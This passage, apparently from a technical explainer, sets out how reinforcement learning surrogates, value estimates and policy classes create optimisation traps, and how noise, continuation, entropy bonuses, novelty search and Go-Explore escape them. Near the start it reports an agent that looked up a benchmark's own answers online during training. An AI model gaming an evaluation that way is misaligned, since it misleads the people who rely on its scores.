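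Their system restores the model and the optimiser's internal state from the checkpoint when entropy falls sharply while the average answer score stays almost flat, for several checks in a row. A fall in entropy alone doesn't trigger this, because a policy that has found good behaviour should become more certain. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate cut from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

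After a rollback to step 20, entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher in validation than the original continuation, which is the only control. Tai and colleagues changed both the learning rate and the entropy bonus and report no run with just one of the changes, so it is unclear which, if either, helped. They also report no repeat runs, so the second attempt might have gone better by chance. The size of the gain is uncertain too, because the score depends on how many rounds of tool use are allowed. The final checkpoint scored 42.3 per cent with 75 rounds and 35.7 per cent with 50.

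Even a recovered reward needs checking against the true objective. Tai and colleagues show a training episode from step 16 in which the agent searched GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and datasets, for the benchmark's own question and answer. They blocked access to such pages in the formal evaluation.

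## Can the learning algorithm create traps of its own?

Training can go wrong even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants, because most practical algorithms optimise a surrogate objective instead of the expected reward itself. A surrogate objective is a proxy for a quantity that is hard to optimise directly. (Classifiers use surrogate losses for the same reason.) In reinforcement learning, expected reward is hard to optimise directly because the policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own actions. After each step, the old samples come from an outdated policy, and collecting new ones takes a lot of time and computation.

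### Reusing old samples

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and its successor PPO reweight old samples to suit the new policy. Both start from the objective

L(θ) = average over old samples of [π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] × A_old(s, a)

Here π_old is the policy that collected the samples, and A_old(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, assuming the old policy chooses all later actions. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one, that action's samples count double.

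For a single choice, this reweighting is exact apart from sampling noise, and L equals the gain in expected reward. In a longer task, a changed policy also reaches different states, but the states and advantages in L still come from the old policy. L then has the right slope at the old policy but can be badly wrong further away.

Suppose an agent earns 1 if it presses a button exactly once in two steps, and it presses with the same probability p at each step. Its expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. If the old policy has p = 0.25, the surrogate gain is p − 0.25, which is a straight line in p.

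| New p | True expected reward | Old reward plus surrogate gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.125 |

The surrogate is highest when the agent always presses, which earns no reward. Its value there exceeds 1, the most reward any policy could earn.

Both algorithms therefore limit how far the policy can move before they collect new samples. TRPO caps the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. PPO changes the objective instead. With ρ for the ratio of new to old probability, each sample contributes

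min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a good action brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a bad one brings none once it is 0.8 times as likely. In the button example, the clipped objective peaks at p = 0.4, where the true reward is 0.48. The next batch then starts from there.

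### Slices through two landscapes

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the surrogate with the true reward on simulated robots that learn to walk and hop. At several stages of training, they moved the policy's parameters along two directions, the algorithm's step and a random direction. At each point of the resulting grid, they calculated the surrogate and estimated the true reward from a million state-action pairs, which gave them matching two-dimensional slices through both landscapes.

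Early in training, the slices of the surrogate and the true reward agreed fairly well. Later, with the usual sample size of about 2,000 per update, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, which suggests that sampling noise was the main cause of its mismatch. Even then, PPO's steps led to lower true reward, so more data alone would not have fixed its surrogate.

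Noise can also make a landscape look worse than it is. Ilyas and colleagues found that slices of the true reward looked jagged when estimated from few attempts but fairly smooth when estimated from many. An algorithm with little data cannot tell good points from bad ones in these slices, even though the underlying landscape has few obstacles.

The advantages in the surrogate were unreliable too. They depend on a critic, whose estimates were off by about 50 per cent on one walking task. The critic fitted its training targets well, but those targets contained its own earlier estimates. Even so, agents trained with the critic earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without it.

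These agents kept improving while their surrogates and gradient estimates were poor, so the slices do not show that the agents were trapped. A step that lowers the reward does lasting harm only if later steps don't make up for it. The experiments also date from 2018 and used policies with only two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipped ratio, but slices from such small networks are weak evidence about how closely a language model's surrogate follows its reward.

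### An update that climbs no landscape

The surrogates of TRPO and PPO have a definite value for a fixed batch, but the usual way of discounting can make a policy gradient method follow updates that are not the gradient of any function.

With a discount factor γ, the gradient of the expected discounted reward is the average of

Σ γ^t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) Q(s_t, a_t)

where Q(s, a) is the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Most implementations leave out the factor γ^t, while Q still discounts later rewards. The omission has a practical attraction. With γ = 0.99, the factor at step 500 is about 0.007, so the correct gradient would nearly ignore whatever happens late in a long episode.

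*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the usual shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. In the paper's example, an agent continues past the first step with probability p₁ and then succeeds with probability p₂, earning 1. The discounted objective is γp₁p₂, so its slopes are γp₂ for p₁ and γp₁ for p₂. This update drops the γ from only the second slope.

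On a real landscape, slope times distance adds up to the height gained, so the total for a round trip is zero. The table shows the update's slopes around a square, with γ = 0.9.

| Part of the trip | Height gained |
|---|---|
| Raise p₁ from 0.1 to 0.9, with p₂ at 0.1 | 0.072 |
| Raise p₂ from 0.1 to 0.9, with p₁ at 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Lower p₁ back to 0.1, with p₂ at 0.9 | −0.648 |
| Lower p₂ back to 0.1, with p₁ at 0.1 | −0.080 |
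| Whole trip | 0.064 |

No landscape can have these slopes, because the trip gains height yet ends where it began. The mismatch is harmless in this task because the update raises both probabilities from every starting point and so still approaches the best policy.

In another of their examples, the update approaches the worst policy. The agent chooses A with the same probability p at every step, and its choice at step 2 also determines the reward at step 3.

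| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | −2 | 100 | 99 |
| Always B | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

Nota and Thomas set γ to 0 for simplicity, so Q contains only the immediate reward. The correct discounted gradient includes only step 1, where A is better by 2, so it raises p. The usual update also gives full weight to step 2, where A is worse by 4, so it lowers p until the agent always chooses B. This is the worst possible policy, whether one counts only the first reward or all three. Nota and Thomas note that long tasks can produce similar failures with γ at 0.99 or higher.

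The failure occurs only when one parameter controls several states. This is common in practice, because neural networks share parameters between states and agents often cannot tell states apart. The mismatch disappears when γ is 1 or every episode has a single step. In a corrected version from October 2026, Nota and Thomas point out that their theorem concerns the exact average update as the policy changes, so PPO or TRPO could still follow the gradient of its surrogate on a fixed batch.

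Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library. All eight leave out the factor, and only one of the original papers acknowledged it. These methods often work well anyway, and Nota and Thomas leave the reason as an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward. This fits how people use the update, since they usually care about the total reward and discount only to make learning easier. But an approximation with a constant bias can lead to the wrong policy, as the task with A and B shows.

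### Small Bellman error, wrong values

Value estimates bring in another substitution. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γQ(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The value error, which is the distance between the estimated and true values, usually cannot be measured. The Bellman error, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation, needs only the estimates and some data. It is zero everywhere only if all the values are correct, so minimising it looks like a safe proxy.

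Errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If e is the value error at the current step and e′ is the average value error at the next step, the Bellman error is e − γe′. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) compares two sets of estimates with γ = 0.99. The first is too high by 100 everywhere, so its Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. The second is wrong by 1 everywhere, with a random sign. Its errors at the next step average zero, so its Bellman error is also 1 in size. The two sets therefore score equally well on the proxy, although the first set's value errors are 100 times larger.

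Missing data makes the problem worse, because the Bellman error can be zero even when the value estimates are wrong. For example, if every reward is 0, every true value is also 0. If the data contain only one move from one state to another, and the discount factor is 0.99, estimates of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second give a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The proxy is already at its best possible value, so further optimisation would not correct the estimates.

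Fujimoto and colleagues used simulated robots to test how often this matters, comparing two methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the equation until they match. Fitted Q-evaluation computes the right-hand side from a frozen copy of the estimates, fits the left-hand side to it, and periodically updates the copy. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error, followed by the value error as a fraction of the average true value. "Own data" came from the policy they were evaluating, and "noisy data" from a version of it that acted at random half of the time and had noise added to its other actions.

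| Robot and data | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, own data | 0.96 / 0.03 | 38.96 / 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy data | 0.09 / 0.50 | 144.04 / 0.25 |
| Humanoid, own data | 1.11 / 0.06 | 45.58 / 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy data | 0.07 / 0.63 | 483.69 / 0.10 |

On the noisy Humanoid data, residual minimisation had a Bellman error some 7,000 times smaller but a value error six times larger, so a developer who watched only the loss would have preferred the worse estimates. Its Bellman error also fell from the own-data run to the noisy-data run, while its value error rose about tenfold.

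The Bellman error is still usable when the data come from the policy under evaluation. It then sets an upper limit on the value error, and the two rise and fall together within a single method. But the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 allows an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the loss used in fitted Q-evaluation follows the value error no more closely than the Bellman error does. They attribute the method's success to repeatedly refreshing the target, which works as long as the network generalises well to actions missing from the data.

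### Learning from a log

Some systems have to learn entirely from data that another policy collected. A shop may have a record of which products its old recommender showed and which ones people bought, but be unwilling to let an untrained policy experiment on its customers. The standard way to estimate a new policy's reward uses the same kind of ratio as PPO:

V(π) = average over the log of [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r

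Here x is what the system knew about the customer, a is the product it showed, r is the reward, and π₀ is the policy that chose the products in the log. If π₀ gives every action some probability, the estimate is correct on average. Researchers have worked to make it less noisy, assuming that a better estimate leads to a better policy.

*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) argues that the landscape matters more. It adapts earlier proofs to show that such an objective can have a number of local maxima that grows exponentially with the number of available actions, and plateaus whose length grows in proportion to that number. Both results are worst cases, but a recommender may have a million actions.

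The local maxima come from shared parameters. There would be none with one customer and a separate logit for each product, but when the same parameters are used for many customers, a change that helps one customer can hurt another. The ten-point data set used earlier for classification is a small example. If a softmax policy samples each label from its predicted probabilities, its expected number of mistakes equals the sigmoid loss, which has a bad local minimum on those points.

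Aouali and Sakhi use a weighted log-likelihood instead:

U(π) = average over the log of g(r, π₀) × log π(a|x)

This amounts to imitating the logged actions, with more weight on those that earned a high reward. The weight can be r / max(π₀, τ), which corrects for how often the old policy chose the action but keeps rare actions from dominating. The logarithm removes the plateau. If the new policy gives an action a probability of one in a million, the slope of π(a) with respect to the action's logit is about one in a million, while the slope of log π(a) is nearly 1. When the logits are linear in the parameters, U is also concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

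The new objective, the weighted log-likelihood, has a different best policy from the original. Suppose two products earn 0.9 and 0.7 on average and the old policy showed both often. The best policy under the original objective always shows the better product, while the best policy under the weighted log-likelihood shows it 56% of the time and the other 44%. Aouali and Sakhi point out that one can deploy the most probable action, which is the same in both cases, but this assumes the policy can choose freely for each customer. On the ten points, with a log of random guesses and a reward of 1 for each correct label, the weighted log-likelihood becomes the logistic loss, whose best solution gets nine of the ten points wrong.

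On all three recommendation data sets tested, with 60,000, 200,000 and a million items, policies trained with the weighted log-likelihoods earned more reward than those trained with the estimators. The log-likelihoods also worked with every batch size and learning-rate schedule tried, whereas small changes to these settings could ruin the estimators' results. However, the log-likelihoods were so inaccurate as estimates of a policy's value that their errors were too large to plot on the same chart as the estimators' errors.

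Comparing two of the estimators, OffCEM and POTEC, better isolates the effect of the landscape, because both have the same best policy given unlimited data. POTEC sorts the items into clusters, learns only which cluster to choose, and leaves the choice within it to a fixed model. It did consistently better than OffCEM. Searching over fewer options makes the landscape easier to optimize, provided that the reduced set still contains a good policy.

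### When the true return has a bad optimum

In tasks with several steps, a restricted policy class can create a local optimum in the true expected reward even if the class contains the best policy. Exact gradients and unlimited data would not remove this local optimum.

Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and every move between them costs 2. If the future matters enough (γ above one half), the best policy is to go right and stay there. Now restrict the agent to policies that choose "right" with the same probability θ in both states. After the first step, the average cost per step is

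(1 − θ)(1 + 3θ)

This is 1 at θ = 0, rises to 1.33 at θ = 1/3, and falls to 0 at θ = 1. When later steps dominate the total, an agent that starts with a small θ therefore learns never to go right. It loses 2 each time it goes right and almost certainly another 2 coming back, because the same small θ applies on the right.

A policy with a separate probability for each state escapes the trap, as long as some episodes start on the right. There, even an agent that normally goes left does better by staying one more step, so it learns to stay. After that, it also does better by moving over from the left.

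Bhandari and Russo turn this into a general condition. Policy improvement means choosing, in each state, the action that would be best if the old policy took over afterwards. For an agent that always goes left, the improved policy is to stay on whichever side it is on. That policy is not in the restricted class, which must treat both states alike. They prove that every stationary point (one where the gradient offers no local improvement) is a global optimum if:

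- policy improvement always leads to another policy in the class
- the one-step problem of choosing that improvement has no bad stationary points of its own
- episodes start in enough different states to cover everywhere the best policy goes
- some technical smoothness conditions hold

Tasks with finitely many states and actions meet these conditions if the class contains every stochastic policy. Some classic control problems meet them with much smaller classes, such as linear policies for controlling a linear system with quadratic cost. If the improved policy is only approximately in the class, the result still bounds how bad a stationary point can be. The result describes the landscape, not how long training takes to cross it, so the softmax plateaus described earlier can still occur.

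Splitting one policy between several agents restricts it in another way. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, consider two cooperating agents that each choose a or b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If they choose a independently with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

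and its slope with respect to p is 3q − 1. While q is below one third, the first agent gains by choosing a less often, and the same holds for the second agent when p is below one third. From p = q = 0.3 both drift towards b and settle for a reward of 1. Neither can improve matters alone, since changing one choice without the other earns nothing. A single controller that assigned a probability to each of the four pairs could shift probability directly from (b, b) to (a, a), and the trap would vanish.

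An agent that cannot see the full state can have a zero gradient even when it could improve its reward on its own. In another example by Zhang and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions without seeing which of three states the system is in. If it chooses each action half the time, it earns 2/3 on average and its gradient is exactly zero, because an action that helps in one state hurts equally in another. Choosing one action a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. The equal split is the worst policy available to the agent, so any noise would push training away from it. This is a much weaker obstacle than the one facing the two agents, where training pulls nearby policies back to the bad optimum.

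Zhang and colleagues prove global convergence for such systems only after adding an entropy bonus for each agent to the objective, strong enough to outweigh all the curvature that the task creates. The proof also requires that no action's probability ever falls below a fixed minimum and that distant agents have little influence on one another. Learning then converges to the best policy for the new objective, up to errors from estimation and from each agent's limited view. For the two agents choosing a or b, a bonus of 0.8 times each agent's entropy (with natural logarithms) is enough to remove the bad optimum. At the only remaining optimum, each agent chooses a about 89 per cent of the time, and they earn 1.59 on average instead of 2.

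## Which methods get training out of a trap, and what does each assume?

A strong enough entropy bonus removed the bad optimum for the two cooperating agents, but it also changed which policy was best. Other methods for escaping a trap have their own drawbacks and assumptions. Some keep the proxy but search its landscape differently, some change the update or the proxy itself, and others change which behaviours the system tries.

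### Noise

The simplest change to the search is to add a random kick to every step:

θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ) + √(2ηT) z

Here z is drawn from a standard normal distribution at each step, and T sets the strength of the noise. In the double well with h = 0.3, plain descent from x = −1 stops in the higher valley, at −1.83. The top of the barrier is 0.47 above that valley and 1.67 above the lower minimum at 2.14. When the noise is weak, the average wait before crossing a barrier of height B grows roughly in proportion to exp(B/T). With T = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, a run takes about 60,000 steps to leave the higher valley and about 7 billion to return.

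Noise therefore favours the proxy's lower minimum, whether or not that is the good solution. With h = −0.3, the same noise moves training from the good solution at 1.83 to the minimum at −2.14 and keeps it there.

Simulated annealing starts with strong noise and reduces it gradually, so a run can cross barriers early and settle later. Lehman and Stanley (2011) caution in *Abandoning Objectives* that it can still miss the global optimum if local optima are everywhere. The time needed to cross a barrier also grows exponentially with its height.

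The noise in SGD is less uniform across the landscape because it comes from differences between the gradients of different examples. It vanishes where a network fits every example so well that each one's gradient is zero. This may help explain why plain SGD stopped so close to the memorised solution in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

### Large steps, momentum and restarts

With large steps, gradient descent can settle only in wide minima. Near a minimum with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance to it by about 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate, so descent can settle there only if η is below 2/c. In the double well, the higher minimum has a curvature of 1.51 and the lower one 2.42. With a learning rate of 1, a run in the higher valley settles at −1.83, while a run in the lower valley bounces between about 1.5 and 2.5. Here large steps keep descent from settling at the minimum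 with the better proxy score. They help only if the solution the designer wants lies in the wider valley.

Momentum carries a run over a barrier if the run starts at a high enough loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a run from x = −3 crosses the barrier and settles at x = 2.14. Without momentum, the same run stops at x = −1.83. Momentum does not carry a run from x = −1 over the barrier, because the loss there is lower than at the top of the barrier.

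Restarting training from different points does not require crossing a barrier. If starting points are spread evenly between −3 and 3, about 55 per cent of them lie in the basin of the lower minimum, and the chance that five runs all miss it is less than 2 per cent. In Safran and Shamir's hardest case, where 90 per cent of runs ended in a spurious minimum, 22 runs would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The method assumes that the good basin is not tiny, and it needs a rule for choosing which run to keep. Designers usually keep the run with the best proxy score, but restarts, unusually, let them choose by a different measure without changing the training.

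### Why escaping saddle points is easier

There are strong guarantees for escaping saddle points, unlike local minima. For example, the function x² − y² has a saddle at the origin. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies y by 1.2 at each step. A run that starts with y = 10⁻¹⁰ needs about 126 steps to reach y = 1, but a random perturbation to y = 0.01 cuts this to about 25.

A large network may pass many saddles, and the delays can build up. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) gives functions on which plain descent from a random start takes exponentially long, whereas descent with occasional random kicks takes polynomial time. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) explains that the points from which descent gets stuck at a saddle form a thin band, and a random kick is very unlikely to land in it.

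Under the guarantee, training reaches an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient's length is at most a chosen tolerance ε and no direction curves downwards by more than a small amount that shrinks with ε. The bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and hardly depends on the number of parameters. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to noisy gradients, for which the bound grows as 1/ε⁴ when the gradients are smooth enough.

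Every local minimum, however bad, meets this definition. At x = −1.83 in the double well, the slope is zero and the curvature is positive, so an algorithm that reaches this point counts as having succeeded. Points on a plateau can meet the definition too. For the loss 1 − exp(−(x − 2)²), both the slope and the curvature at x = −4 are below 10⁻¹³ in size, so that point counts as a solution for any realistic ε.

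### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus changes the objective. Training maximises J + τH, where H is the policy's entropy and τ sets the size of the bonus. With a separate logit for each action, the best policy under this objective is

π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(b)/τ)

For the three options with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the optimal policy under a bonus of τ = 0.1 chooses the best option 73 per cent of the time and the second-best 27 per cent. With τ = 0.02, the best option's share rises to 99 per cent. Mei and Osband (2026) describe this trade as faster convergence to a biased optimum in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*.

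To see the gain in speed, suppose only the two better options remain and the best has probability p. The slope of the objective with respect to the difference between their logits is

p(1 − p) [0.1 + τ log((1 − p)/p)]

At p = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the bonus makes this slope 5.6 times as steep. But the slope is still multiplied by p(1 − p), as it was for the penalty that failed to prevent models from declining every question, so at p = 10⁻⁶ it is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. An entropy bonus is therefore better at preventing a policy from becoming nearly certain than at reversing that certainty. It also assumes that spreading probability across actions is harmless, which is doubtful if some actions are dangerous.

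### From an easy objective to the final one

Continuation methods start with an easier version of the objective and change it gradually into the final one. One way to make a landscape easier is to blur it, replacing the value at each point with an average over a normal distribution of width s around that point. For the double well, the slope of the blurred proxy is

x³/4 + (0.75s² − 1)x − h

When s is above about 1.15, this slope always increases with x, so there is one valley and no trap. With h = 0.3 and s = 1.5, descent from x = −1 ends at 0.41. As s falls to 1, then 0.5, then 0, the minimum moves to 1.37, then 1.96, then 2.14. The left-hand valley reappears, but by then the run is to the right of the barrier.

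Continuation works here because the lower valley is also the one that remains after blurring. Blurring can make a deep but narrow valley disappear into a broad, shallow one, and continuation would then lead away from the proxy's best point. With h = −0.3, the single minimum starts at −0.41 and ends at −2.14, so a successful continuation replaces a good solution with a bad one.

Designers can also build the easier stages by hand, for example by training a language model first on partial credit and then on an all-or-nothing reward. Lehman and Stanley object that this requires knowing the stepping stones to the solution in advance. For an ambitious task, the designer may not be able to identify them.

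### Delightful Policy Gradient

Delightful Policy Gradient keeps both the reward and the softmax policy but changes the weight of each action in the update. Ian Osband introduced it in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). The surprisal of an action is −log π(a), which is large when the policy seldom chooses it. An action's delight is its advantage A(a) times its surprisal, and its weight is

w(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−delight(a)/k))

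where k is a setting called the temperature. A rare action that turns out well gets a weight near 1. A rare action that turns out badly gets a weight near 0. Each logit then changes at the rate

w(a)π(a)A(a) − π(a) Σ w(b)π(b)A(b)

With all weights equal to 1 the sum is zero, and the ordinary rule returns.

Suppose a policy has become almost certain of the second-best of the three options. The table gives the speed of each logit in hundred-thousandths.

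| Option | Probability | Ordinary update | Temperature 1 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (1.0) | 0.1% | 10.4 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Second-best (0.9) | 99.4% | 388 | 0.0 | −8.0 |
| Bad (0.1) | 0.5% | −398 | −6.8 | −2.0 |

Under the ordinary update, the bad option again helps the second-best one, whose logit rises 37 times as fast as the best one's. At temperature 1, the bad option's weight drops to about 0.015 and this effect almost disappears. The best option's logit rises no faster than before, but the policy moves towards that option because the second-best one's logit no longer outgrows it.

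The weight has to depend on surprisal as well as advantage. With advantage alone, the bad option's weight would stay at about 0.31 however rare the option became, which is too large to stop the second-best option from gaining.

Mei and Osband prove a bound on the escape time for the limit in which the temperature approaches zero. Let j be the option that the policy is stuck on and K the number of options. From a start sufficiently close to certainty on j, where the best option has at least an equal share of the remaining probability, the escape takes at most

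4K / (Δ(1 − π(j))) × log(π(j)/π(best))

units of training time, where Δ is the difference in reward between the best option and j. They call this logarithmic, compared with a possibly exponential time for the ordinary update. The logarithm applies to the ratio of the two probabilities, but the bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − π(j)). If the probability outside j shrinks tenfold in equal proportions, from 0.6 to 0.06 per cent, and the best option has half of it, the bound becomes about 14 times longer. The bound also covers only the time until the policy either rates the best option as highly as j or leaves the region where the proof applies. A separate theorem shows that the method eventually reaches the best option, given exact gradients and a separate logit for each action in each state.

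In simulations with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, as Δ was reduced from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ with the new method and faster with the ordinary policy gradient. Another experiment trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, after first training it to give the same wrong digit for every image. The more of this preliminary training the network had, the worse the ordinary policy gradient did after 10,000 steps of recovery. The new method's error, averaged over 100 runs per setting, stayed flat. The starting point is artificial, much like pretraining on random labels, but the experiment shows that the benefit can persist when images share parameters.

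A counterexample by Mei and Osband shows that it need not. An agent lands in one of two states with equal probability and must press a button with the same probability p in both. Pressing earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and not pressing earns nothing. The expected reward is −45p, so the best policy never presses. The ordinary update changes the logit at the rate −45p(1 − p), which always lowers p. At a temperature near zero, the delightful update gives

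5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p)

This is zero at p = 1/11, and training settles there with an average reward of about −4.1. At temperature 1 it settles near p = 0.116, which is worse. The update discards the loss of 100 because pressing has a negative advantage in that state. The only remaining signal against pressing is the advantage of not pressing, which is 100p and so shrinks as p falls.

Neural networks routinely share parameters, so this failure matters for tasks with rare disasters. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) describes the update as deliberately biased and not an estimate of the standard policy gradient. However, the learning curves in *Delightful Policy Gradient* match or exceed those of PPO and two other methods on 28 simulated control tasks. Those comparisons come from the method's own codebase and do not test for disasters of this kind.

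### Searching for new behaviour

None of these methods helps much if the system never tries the behaviour it needs. Lehman and Stanley take the extreme approach of ignoring the objective during the search. Their novelty search gives each candidate x the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier novel ones. The search then breeds from the candidates with the highest scores. It uses evolution, which makes random changes to networks and selects among them, instead of gradients.

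In their main test, a simulated robot navigates a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal. The ordinary score measures how far from the goal the robot finishes. Novelty search also considers only the robot's final position, but rewards it for stopping where no robot has stopped before. The same evolutionary algorithm ran with each score, and a control assigned scores at random.

| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random scores |
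|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, selecting by the distance score worked no better than selecting at random. Even in the medium maze, it needed about three times as many trials as novelty. With the two walls removed, robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty's advantage almost disappeared.

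The results of novelty search also depend on what counts as different behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. With that description, a robot in a dead end looks the same as one equally far from the goal but on the right route. The method also needs a correct test for success, since it checks every candidate to know when to stop.

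### Large spaces and quality diversity

Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, object that earlier tests of novelty search limited the number of possible different solutions. On a task with a much larger solution space, they found no advantage in selecting for novelty alone over selecting for fitness. Gomes (2013), writing on robot swarms, warns that much of a novelty search can go into exploring behaviours that are new but useless.

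The success of novelty search seems to depend more on how many useless behaviours are easy to reach than on the number of dimensions in the behaviour space. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial, the behaviour space had 400 dimensions, yet the search solved the hard maze about as quickly as it had with fewer dimensions. The maze's walls still limited where the robots could go. In the open maze, novelty search nearly always failed, even though the behaviour space had only two dimensions.

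Quality-diversity methods use the objective again, but only to compare similar behaviours. MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. It repeatedly picks one of these candidates, makes a random change, and tests the result. The new candidate is kept if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the current occupant. In a maze, a robot halfway along the detour doesn't have to outscore one in the dead end, because they occupy different cells.

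The reply only partly answers the objection, because the designer still has to choose the behaviours that define the cells. *Quality Diversity* (2016) explains why a poor choice can prevent the search from finding the best solutions on deceptive problems. A robot's final position works well in a maze, because a search that keeps reaching new positions must eventually reach the goal. The number of legs on a simulated creature is a less helpful guide to how well it walks. The paper proposes using several descriptions of behaviour at once, so that one can guide the search while another records the variety the designer wants.

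*DEI* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to programs that fight each other in a simulated computer memory. It groups the programs in an archive by how much memory they touch and by their length multiplied by their survival time. The fitness that decides which programs stay in the archive changes during the search, so *DEI* tests their quality separately against a fixed set of human-written opponents.

### Returning before exploring

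An agent can also find a promising place and then fail to get back to it. Suppose that reaching a distant room takes 100 exact moves, and the agent explores by acting at random a tenth of the time. It gets back to the room only about once in 38,000 attempts. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call this derailment, and they use "detachment" for when an agent loses track of areas worth exploring.

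Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited, grouped into cells of similar states. It picks an archived state, returns to it without exploring on the way, and only then tries random actions. If it reaches a new cell, or a known one by a better route, it updates the archive. On the task of 20 correct choices in a row, an agent that could save its position after each correct choice and always continue from the furthest one would need about 40 tries instead of about a million episodes.

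On video games, Go-Explore returned to earlier states by restoring a saved state of the simulator. This finds sequences of actions but doesn't produce a policy that can handle unexpected situations, so a second stage trained a policy using the sequences as demonstrations. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first account of the method, notes that this differs from learning from human demonstrations only in that the demonstrations are produced automatically. The table compares the results with those of the best earlier algorithms. The final scores come from games with some randomness added.

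| Game | Earlier best | Average human | Sequences found | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,351 | 13,385 | 7,588 |

A trained policy can improve on its demonstrations or fall well short of them. On a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, PPO received no reward in a billion frames. Adding a bonus for reaching rarely visited states also failed, even with the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as much experience. Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

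Restoring states is a considerable advantage that most earlier algorithms did not use. A version that instead trained a policy to return to chosen cells averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, using cells built from hand-picked features such as room and position. The version that restored states averaged 1.7 million with the same kind of features. So the method can work without restoring states, though less efficiently. Both versions need cells that distinguish the intermediate states needed for progress without creating a new cell for every trivial difference.

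Human demonstrations let the agent avoid searching for a solution, but they require someone who can perform the task. The agent can imitate the demonstrations or start practising from points along a successful one. Starting from those points gives it early rewards without adding hints that it could exploit.

### Starting next to the goal

The method in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) needs only one state in which the task is complete, such as a key already in its lock. The robot first practises from positions a few random movements away from that state. The method keeps the starting positions from which the robot succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and finds new ones by making more random movements from those. As the robot improves, its starting positions spread further from the completed state. The robot therefore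 keeps practising where some attempts succeed and others fail, which a policy gradient needs.

The reward remains 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With the reverse curriculum, robots learned to place a ring on a peg and to insert and turn a key from a wide range of distant positions, in experiments with five random seeds. When training instead started from positions all over the target area, they succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and about 2 per cent with the key, and only from positions very near the goal.

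The method assumes that the designer can start an episode with the robot in any state, that the designer knows one goal state, and that random movements can take the robot from the goal to the intended starts and back. A task with irreversible steps, such as breaking an egg, violates the last assumption. All the experiments were simulations, where resetting a robot is easy.

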